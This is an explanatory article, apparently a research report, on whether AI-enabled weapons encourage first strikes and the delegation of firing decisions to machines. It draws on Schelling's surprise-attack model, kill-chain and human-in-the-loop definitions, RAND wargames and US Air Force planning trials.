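# Do AI-enabled weapons push states to strike first and hand firing decisions to machines? The evidence from wargames

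## The two claims and the games used to test them

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon or defence system that uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to help find, identify, rank or engage targets. Such a system can work faster than a human crew and, at some tasks, more accurately. Many analysts infer two dangers from this. One is that a state that has such weapons, or fears a rival's, will attack first. The other is that commanders will stop approving each shot, either because a person is too slow or because the machine seems good enough to trust. The United States and China have never fought each other with these weapons, so researchers use wargames instead. These are simulated crises in which players make the decisions and organisers work out the consequences.

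### From detection to firing

Militaries use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps from noticing an object to shooting at it. For example, when a warship's radar detects something moving towards the ship, the crew must pick the object out of the clutter, identify it, track it, rank it against everything else in the sky, decide whether to shoot, shoot, and then check what they hit. Militaries can use machine learning at any of these steps.

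When militaries are finding and identifying targets, AI mostly increases the amount of data they can process. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used neural networks to recognise and classify possible targets in battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the report of a Harvard study group. Software can also combine sources that analysts would otherwise compare by hand. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage, and Ukraine used tools from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence before precision strikes around Kherson.

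The next stage is ranking targets. Palantir took over Project Maven, and its Maven Smart System now helps commanders turn such data into targets. Software at this stage affects which targets a person considers and for how long, although it fires nothing. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators get very little time to check that a proposed target is legitimate. For reasons like these, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, not only the drone or missile at the end of it.

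At that far end, AI steers the weapon and sometimes fires it. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep chasing a target the operator had chosen even after the radio link dropped, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly choose the target as well, with no link to an operator.

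The speed of such a system is easy to state. Its accuracy is harder to state, because it can either miss a real threat or flag something harmless. Suppose a ship's software classifies 95 per cent of objects correctly, hostile and harmless alike, and 100 objects come within range, two of them missiles. It will probably catch both missiles, but it will also flag about five of the 98 harmless objects. Most of its alarms will therefore be false, and a commander who has heard only the 95 per cent figure may not realise this.

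People make the same mistakes without AI, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings.

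### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The engagement decision is the decision to fire on a particular target. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects targets and fires unsupervised. Delegation means letting a machine make the engagement decision without a person approving each shot, so a commander who switches from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop has delegated, even though a person still supervises.

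The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, also distinguishes weapons mainly by whether a person or the machine selects the targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that a weapon system counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose targets and fire on them without further input from a person, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. Both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

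The same weapon can operate with a person either in the loop or on the loop. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The difference often depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how forces may fire. Researchers can therefore ask players to write rules of engagement for a weapon and then check whether those rules require a person's approval.

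Having a person in the loop does not guarantee control, though. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while people were in the loop. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, partly blames automation that left the operators without a proper understanding of what the system was doing. An operator on the loop may also have too little time to intervene. If a missile will hit in 20 seconds and the operator needs 30 to understand the situation, the right to stop the system is useless. The Department of Defense had accepted part of this reasoning by 2012, when an earlier version of the directive let supervised systems choose and engage targets, other than people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise.

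These distinctions became openly disputed in politics in 2026, as military use of AI targeting grew. Pentagon officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and that its users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered faster adoption of military AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). It is also in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models,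 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence but that today's AI is too unreliable to run them. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, which Morse expected the full court to grant (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels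 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Four claims and a separate danger

A first strike is a deliberate attack made before the other side has attacked. Preemption is a first strike made because the other side seems about to attack. The worries about first strikes and delegation each contain two claims, and a game can test each of the four separately.

1. Having AI-enabled weapons makes a state likelier to strike first. A test would give the weapons to some teams and ordinary forces to others, and count how many in each group attack first.
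2. Facing AI-enabled weapons makes a state likelier to strike first, for instance because its leaders fear losing their forces before they can use them. Here the players' own forces stay the same, and the organisers vary what they tell players about the rival's.
3. Greater speed leads commanders to delegate. The organisers vary how fast the weapons act, or how long players have before an attack lands, and look at the rules of engagement.
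4. Greater accuracy leads commanders to delegate. The organisers vary the accuracy they state for the weapon and again look at the rules of engagement.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a captain may let a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles without wanting to start a war, and a president may order a surprise attack in which officers approve every shot. A game's comparison group also limits what it can test. If every team has an AI-enabled weapon and only its accuracy differs, the game can show the effect of accuracy, but not whether having the weapon made anyone more aggressive.

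Inadvertent escalation is the worsening of a conflict through deliberate acts whose effect nobody intended. Suppose a captain, worried about missiles, sets the ship's defences to fire automatically. The system shoots down a patrol aircraft, and the aircraft's government takes this for an opening attack and sinks the ship. The captain chose to delegate, but neither side chose a first strike in the sense of deciding to start a war. The Belfer Center group warns of this kind of sequence when it says that heavy use of AI in decision-making could lead to unintended engagements and leave diplomats less time to calm a crisis.

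If researchers recorded only who fired first, they would count the captain's case as a first strike, so they also need to know what players meant to do. The remedy also depends on intent. A government tempted to attack needs a reason to wait, such as confidence that its forces would survive a blow, while preventing an accidental war requires better-tested weapons, tighter rules of engagement and a way to tell the other side quickly that the shot was a mistake.

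### How a wargame runs

A wargame starts from a scenario, a written account of the crisis up to the moment when play begins. The organisers then assign each player a role, such as head of government, military commander, or member of a team that advises one of them. The game is played in rounds called moves, in which the players read the latest news, argue, and choose what to do. Between moves, the organisers determine the results of those choices, a step called adjudication. They may rely on experts' judgement, on fixed rules and dice, or on a computer model. Afterwards the players and organisers hold a debrief, where players explain why they acted as they did. For studying inadvertent escalation, the debrief can matter more than the moves, because it is often the only record of what players intended.

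*Human vs. Machine* (2024), for example, compared human experts with language models in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China in 2026. Players on the American side get a briefing, a reader on military capabilities and a list of possible responses. Their goal is to protect a carrier strike group without letting the crisis escalate. In the first of two moves, they recommend a response and write rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. They also fill in surveys before and after the game.

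How much a game can prove depends mostly on how often it is run and whether anything varies between runs. An exploratory wargame is run once or a few times, without a comparison group, to bring out ideas and problems. It is good for finding possibilities that nobody had written down, such as two automated systems reacting to each other in a way that surprises both crews. But if the crisis ends badly, nobody can tell whether it would have ended just as badly without the AI, because the scenario, a forceful player or luck might explain the outcome.

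In an experimental wargame, the organisers deal with this by running the same game with many players or teams and randomly varying one or more facts, called treatments, between them. *Human vs. Machine* varied two, the accuracy of the weapon and the training of its crew. Each was either high or low, which made four versions of the game. The effect of accuracy on delegation is the average result of the two high-accuracy versions minus the average result of the two low-accuracy versions. Comparing the effect of accuracy at each level of training can also show whether accuracy matters more when the crew is well trained. Because the versions were assigned at random, a large difference across enough teams is unlikely to come from the players' personalities. The drawback is that the game must be simpler, usually short and with choices narrow enough to count, so there is good reason to doubt its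 realism.

In a language-model game, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the players' decisions. Senior officers are scarce and busy, but researchers can run a model through the same crisis hundreds of times and change a single sentence between runs. The results are direct evidence of how models behave when they have to give orders, but they are evidence about human commanders only to the extent that models and people behave alike. This is why *Human vs. Machine* put both through the same scenario.

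Games also differ in who plays the enemy. In a two-sided game, people play both governments and each reacts to the other. In a "1.5-sided" game, people play one side and the organisers script the opponent's moves in advance. Every team then faces the same provocation at the same moment, so differences between teams come from the treatment or the players, not from an unusually aggressive opponent. But a scripted opponent cannot panic over the players' new weapons and attack early, which is one of the things analysts fear. Researchers can therefore use a 1.5-sided game to study how one government responds to a threat, but not how two frightened governments provoke each other.

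## Why speed and accuracy might reward striking first and delegating

The worry about first strikes is older than AI. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could still go to war because each fears that the other will attack first. In the version that later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because they think the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

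### When waiting costs more than striking

Schelling's test compares the costs of two mistakes: attacking a rival who would have stayed peaceful, and failing to attack one who was about to strike. Count peace as a cost of zero. Let c1 be the cost of striking a peaceful rival, c2 the cost when both sides strike, c3 the cost of waiting when the rival strikes, and p the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will strike. On average, waiting costs p × c3, and striking costs (1 − p) × c1 + p × c2. Striking is therefore cheaper when

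p > c1 / (c1 + c3 − c2)

Suppose the three costs are 20, 60 and 80. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 80 − 60), or 0.5, so the leader strikes only if an attack seems more likely than not. Now suppose the rival acquires AI targeting that can find and destroy most of the leader's forces in a surprise attack, which raises c3 to 140. The threshold falls to 0.2. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent will now strike instead of waiting, even though the rival's intentions haven't changed. If the leader instead buys an AI-enabled defence that lowers c3 to 70, the threshold rises to about 0.67 and AI makes war less likely.

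The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which features of a weapon matter.

| What changes | c1 | c2 | c3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.50 |
| The rival's AI targeting makes a surprise attack worse | 20 | 60 | 140 | 0.20 |
| The leader's AI defence blunts a surprise attack | 20 | 60 | 70 | 0.67 |
| AI makes every attack by the rival deadlier | 20 | 120 | 140 | 0.50 |
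| Cheap drones make it less costly to attack a peaceful rival | 5 | 60 | 80 | 0.20 |
| The leader's forces would survive a surprise attack | 20 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

Deadlier weapons do not by themselves increase the incentive to strike first. If c2 and c3 rise by the same amount, the threshold does not change, because it depends on how much more a leader loses by waiting than by striking at the same time as the rival. In the last row that difference is zero, so even a leader who is certain the rival will attack gains nothing by striking first.

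The formula also separates two of the claims that a game can test. A rival's weapons mostly change c3, while a leader's own weapons can change c1 and c2, for instance by destroying some of the rival's missiles before launch. If c1 drops below zero, meaning that attacking a peaceful rival would leave the leader better off, the leader may strike first without fearing an attack, which would not be preemption.

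### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling asked whether small fears of attack could build on each other, with each side growing more likely to attack because it expects the other to. He found that they do not when players calculate coolly and know each other's basic chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. Fear then either leads both sides to attack or has no effect. In his example, which has a threshold of 0.5, both sides hold back if each has a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack, and both attack if each has an 80 per cent chance. If only one side is at 80 per cent, both still attack, because the calmer side has to strike first and the other side knows it.

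The answer changes when leaders depend on a warning system that makes mistakes. An operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A frightened government will therefore accept weaker evidence of an attack. This causes more false alarms, each of which could lead it to "retaliate" against a rival who has done nothing. The rival then has more to fear, so it accepts weaker evidence too.

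Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its chance of a mistaken attack for every point the other adds. If something raises one side's chance by a point, that side's chance eventually rises by about 1.33 points in total and the other's by about 0.67. If each side adds more than a point for every point the other adds, the increases don't level off on their own. A leader who fires on a false alarm thinks the war has already begun, so this is a route to inadvertent escalation, although outsiders would see a first strike.

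Machine learning could make warning systems better at telling planes from seagulls. Schelling expected most such improvements to help, but he showed that some could leave both sides with more false alarms, depending on how they change the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. He also concluded, contrary to the logic of a race for faster weapons, that a government can make itself safer by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, or even by paying for the rival's warning system.

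### Ninety seconds to decide

The case for delegation starts with how little time a crew has to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 90 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 27 kilometres. If an officer needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot, the crew can approve six shots in sequence. If software prepares each decision so that approval takes three seconds, they can approve 30. In practice they have less time, because the ship's interceptors need time to reach the missile. If the crew must fire at least 30 seconds before impact, the numbers fall to four and 20.

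Even the slow crew can keep a human in the loop against one missile, but not against ten at once. The captain can let the system fire by itself, or give a single approval for everything inbound, which is also delegation because nobody approves each shot. The captain can also press the officers to approve faster, but three seconds may be enough only to press a button. Radar that detected the missiles at 54 kilometres would double the warning to 180 seconds, so AI that improves detection can weaken the case for letting AI fire.

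Some defences against missiles and mortar shells can already fire without a person for this reason, as Altmann and Sauer (2017) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Those systems shoot at objects, within tight limits and in fairly predictable surroundings. Altmann and Sauer worry more about weapons that would hunt vehicles or people in the open, and they think competition is driving governments towards these. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

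Accuracy could lead to delegation even when there is plenty of time. Reviewing a target helps only when the machine is wrong and the reviewer notices. If the machine misidentifies ten targets in 100 and the reviewer catches half of those mistakes, review prevents five wrongful shots for every 100 targets. If the machine misidentifies only one in 100, the same review prevents one wrongful shot for every 200 targets and takes just as much time. A commander could reasonably decide that review is no longer worth the delay.

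The human reviewer may also perform worse with an automated aid. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on nuclear risk, describes an experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on a monitoring task. People without an automated aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and completely reliable instruments. Psychologists call this automation bias. A game that records only the rules of engagement would not capture this bias, because the rules would still include a human in the loop.

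### Losing at machine speed

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, links the speed of weapons to the fear of losing. At an event described in *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, he argued that fighting at machine speed can help a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster. He also argued that leaders are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear systems when they doubt their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders who expect to lose before they have time to think may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed, or may give commanders advance permission to launch. Neither policy requires a machine to make the decision,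 but both leave less time to discover a mistake.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, shares this fear. He told the World Economic Forum (2018) that people might "think they're going to lose if they hesitate". In Schelling's terms, that belief would raise c3 whether or not the rival's AI works as well as advertised, because leaders act on what they believe about it.

Altmann and Sauer describe two routes to war, one deliberate and one accidental. In the accidental route, two countries in a severe crisis have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may be lost before it can be used. It might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or react to a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction, and counter-attack. Neither military can test the outcome beforehand, because neither has the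 other's software.

Altmann and Sauer use two commercial examples to show that algorithms can behave this way. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 computerised high-speed trading played an essential part in a "flash crash" of American share prices. Scharre, the CNAS analyst, has used the same comparison to warn of a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict too quickly for people to control. He repeated the warning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. CNAS (2018) points out that stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no similar safeguard.

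The comparison explains how a fight could start better than how it could become a major war. Share prices can collapse in minutes because trades happen almost instantly, but missiles, aircraft and ships take time to reach their targets, and ammunition eventually runs out. Leaders would often have time to stop after the first exchange. It is harder to know whether they would want to, because people may already be dead and each government may doubt that the other's attack was a mistake.

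People have sometimes kept false alarms from escalating. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Another Cold War false alarm came from a training tape accidentally loaded into a warning system. Altmann and Sauer note that missiles then took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so officers had time to check. Their case against autonomy is largely that it removes this time.

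Altmann and Sauer also argue that a state might attack first deliberately, without a false alarm. Unmanned weapons keep its own soldiers out of danger, losing cheap drones costs little, and swarms attacking from many directions are hard to stop. They concede that none of these advantages is enough alone, but think that together they give a strong incentive to attack first. In the formula, the first two lower c1 and the third raises c3 for the side that waits. The escalation they describe requires both sides to have the weapons, a condition that is useful for designing games. If only one side has them, machines cannot trigger attacks by each other, although the owner may still find it easier to use force.

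### From a conventional defeat to a nuclear threat

If a country with better AI is winning quickly with conventional weapons, the losing government may escalate by threatening or using nuclear weapons to stop it. The losing government may also fear that its nuclear weapons will be destroyed. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that sensors everywhere, AI to process their data, and precise non-nuclear missiles could together endanger mobile nuclear forces. An attacker might then disarm a rival without using nuclear weapons. According to Altmann and Sauer, the ability to attempt such a strike would make the rival more nervous even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work.

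Some evidence from simulated leaders supports the first half of this argument. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes a crisis simulation its author ran hundreds of times. Nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before the state was collapsing. The author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people. This suggests that approaching defeat creates pressure to use nuclear weapons first, but an enemy winning quickly with conventional artillery and aircraft would create the same pressure as one using AI.

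*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* doubts that speed adds much here. Military planners already expect to consider nuclear weapons when a conventional war is going badly and time is short, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. The article makes an exception for countries that run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, because an attack on those systems could look like preparation for a nuclear strike even if the attacker only wanted to win the conventional battle.

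### Reasons to expect less

The most hopeful reply is that AI will give leaders better information, but this helps only if the information is correct, reassuring and short enough to use. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a president more minutes to decide, and better analysis may expose a false warning. If the rival is peaceful, good information should also lower p. Information can also reveal a chance to attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writers dwell on risks such as flash wars and neglect AI's bargaining advantages, yet it predicts that algorithms will help states find "windows of opportunity and risk". Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI will overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and worsen their mental blind spots.

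A stronger reply is that many nuclear forces would survive. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker must track all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to the weapons, and hit them before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones are small, with little power and poor communications, and an attacker would need an enormous number of sensors to follow submarines even through known narrow passages. AI alone does not solve these problems, though *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that faster progress in batteries, communications and strike weapons would increase the danger. For a country with forces that are hard to find, c3 is close to c2 and the threshold is close to 1, while a country with a few missiles at known bases has much more reason to worry.

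AI can also help the side that is hiding. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, resistance to cyberattacks, and "mission command", in which junior officers decide how to carry out a general order. Decoys and scattered forces make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Large numbers of cheap weapons can do the same, but Altmann and Sauer also expect them to tempt attackers, so the effect of mass depends on how a military uses it.

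The other main objection is that leaders do not want to give up control. A general who cannot predict when a weapon will fire cannot manage a crisis, and may lose friendly forces to it. The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds two technical obstacles: an enemy could manipulate the data a system receives, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Some governments may still find automation attractive because it could make nuclear threats more effective, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. And leaders who are reluctant to automate a nuclear launch may still be willing to automate a destroyer's guns, where the stakes are lower and the incoming missile is already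 in the air.

How much control people give up may also depend on their experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that users will trust a new technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War showed too little trust when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were available. The article's author and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it. An officer who has used a system for years could therefore respond to it quite differently from a student who has just read its stated accuracy.

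### What players should do if the arguments are right

If Schelling's threshold describes real leaders, players who learn that a rival's AI makes surprise attacks more damaging should attack at lower levels of suspicion, and players whose own forces are safe should wait. Organisers would also need to ask players how likely an attack by the rival seemed, to tell whether the rival's AI had lowered the threshold or made the rival look more aggressive, since either could lead players to order an attack.

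If Horowitz is right, players who expect to lose quickly will loosen control over their weapons early in the crisis, especially if they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive. Altmann and Sauer's work suggests that accidental escalation will be worst when both sides have autonomous swarms, and that players with cheap unmanned forces will launch more deliberate attacks. Under the nuclear argument, the losing team should make nuclear threats as its conventional forces collapse, whether or not it has AI.

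A flash war would look different in a game's records. Players would give cautious orders, their automated systems would react to each other, and no player would say in the debrief that they had wanted a war. Organisers can observe this only in a two-sided game that lets those systems interact.

The arithmetic of the missile attack implies that players will let machines fire at large missile salvos but will still approve shots at crewed ships and aircraft themselves. If accuracy matters separately, players with a more accurate weapon should delegate more even when they have time to review each target. But if commanders value control as highly as the sceptics think, neither larger salvos nor more accurate weapons will make them delegate much more, and some will accept a slower defence and greater risk to their own crew to keep the final decision.

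## Exploratory games and military staff trials

Analysts who warn that AI could escalate a conflict at machine speed often point to the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, said in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the aim was to explore whether conflicts can also escalate at machine speed if militaries make decisions at that speed. The scenario is set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, up to full autonomy.

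### From a one-ship blockade to a missile attack

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves.

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supports Chinese commanders' decisions. The attack had little effect because China had done so little to modernise its carriers.
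2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China watched and did nothing else.
3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The bewildered Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
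5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard, which caused the first deaths of the game.
6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkakus. Despite their missile defences, the fleets took some damage and casualties. They withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

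The Americans said that if play had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong recalled that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The moves suggest that speed was only part of the explanation. The Americans and Japanese sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which does not sound like a split-second reaction. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on two other causes: the Americans could not work out the purpose of the one-ship blockade, and attacking an uncrewed machine seemed to carry little risk. China may have seen the cargo ship and the aircraft as safe targets, yet attacking them led to the loss of its submarine. Each attack was deliberate but had effects that the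 attacker probably didn't intend, so "inadvertent escalation" is a fair description, although the game is weaker evidence for a flash war.

Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The game went roughly that way until the submarine sank. Wong said it was "a different game" after the first deaths.

The two sides also divided the work between people and machines in opposite ways. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary of RAND's analysis, escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop to think and a lost drone gives less reason for revenge. Japan and the United States mostly fought this way. China left many decisions to AI while putting crews at risk, the combination RAND considers most dangerous. But the more cautious side also let China set the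 pace. A military could take this as a reason to delegate more, although this was a single game and the Chinese team may simply have been bolder.

In this sequence, nobody started a war out of fear of the other side's AI. The American cyberattack came closest to a first strike, since it targeted an AI system when China had so far only made a declaration. But it was a response to that declaration, and it cut one carrier off from its software, which is far less than trying to disarm a rival. China was the first to destroy anything, but it did so after its blockade had failed, as part of a campaign to keep Japanese ships in port rather than to preempt an attack. The unmanned systems did make small attacks seem less risky. Altmann and Sauer expected attackers to take more risks when they could lose only machines, and in this game it also mattered that the victims were losing only machines.

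### Automatic fire as a threat

RAND's players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve and commitment. Such signalling is a reason to delegate firing decisions even when there is plenty of time. A commander can set a ship's missile defences to fully autonomous to warn a rival that the ship will shoot back at once, without anyone aboard hesitating or asking the capital for permission.

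In 2019, Michael Horowitz imagined that President Kennedy had programmed the navy's weapons during the Cuban missile crisis to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the American blockade. Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, retells the example in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. If Soviet leaders believed the threat, they could no longer hope that Kennedy would lose his nerve. Cold War strategists compared such a commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. But the machine would then have to deal with every ambiguous incident, including those in which a frightened human commander would have held back.

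The threat of automatic fire works only if the rival knows about it and believes it. In the RAND game, China watched the exercise with the fully autonomous missile defences and still went ahead with its blockade. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that a remotely piloted craft differs from an autonomous one in its software, which an adversary cannot verify from a distance. A government can announce automatic fire while quietly keeping a human in the loop, or switch back as soon as the crisis gets worse.

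A commander who switches to automatic fire to look tough still risks the weapon's mistakes. Researchers can easily miss this motive. If they vary only a weapon's accuracy or the time available to use it, they will not notice that some players would delegate to a slow, mediocre system because doing so looks tough.

Keeping people in danger can also send a signal. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones. An attacker who kills people can expect a much stronger response, which fits what happened after the submarine sank. RAND also found that allies may not see replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones as a weaker commitment to defend them.

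### Robot vehicles and the radio link

A smaller RAND game gives another reason to delegate firing decisions to machines. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to fights between American and Russian companies of roughly a hundred soldiers each. Participants played a baseline game and then a game with AI. The new rules covered remote-controlled combat vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and countermeasures such as jamming.

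Compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit. For instance, an enemy who knocks out the crewed control vehicles also effectively disables the robots (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose*, 2021). The main advantage of autonomy here is that the vehicle does not depend on a radio link. If a distant operator must approve each shot, jamming the link stops the vehicle from firing. The army can then put a crew back in the vehicle, accept that it will sometimes be useless, or let it fire by itself.

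Engineers may make this choice long before a crisis. Founders Pledge expects many or most future remotely piloted systems to have autonomous functions that switch on when communications fail. If those functions include firing, enemy jamming could hand the firing decision to the machine without any commander choosing at that moment to give up control. A game in which players pick a setting during the crisis would not capture this.

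As in the larger game, players treated the vehicles as expendable, using them as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait. They also discussed which weaknesses engineers would need to fix before commanders were likely to accept the vehicles. Tarraf and colleagues note that the Russian side could stay in place because the game gave players little reconnaissance and artillery, and that the vehicles might have looked better or worse in a more mobile battle. The game also provides no evidence about who would start a war, because it began after the fighting had started.

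### Faster plans

The US Air Force measured how AI affects the speed of planning in three 2025 trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers, most of them from private companies, built tools for "battle managers", the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

| Trial | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Proposed solutions to problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Staff made decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors on a par with human ones |
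| DASH-2, July | Ranked the weapons available for each target | Recommendations came 16 times faster | Error rates similar to people's, with about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations valid |
| DASH-3, September | Drafted courses of action | Up to 90 per cent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | 97 per cent valid for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

A cut of 90 per cent would bring 19 minutes down to about two. These are large gains, but the comparisons favour the software in several ways. In DASH-1, American and Canadian staff first worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Practice from the first scenario probably accounts for part of the improvement.

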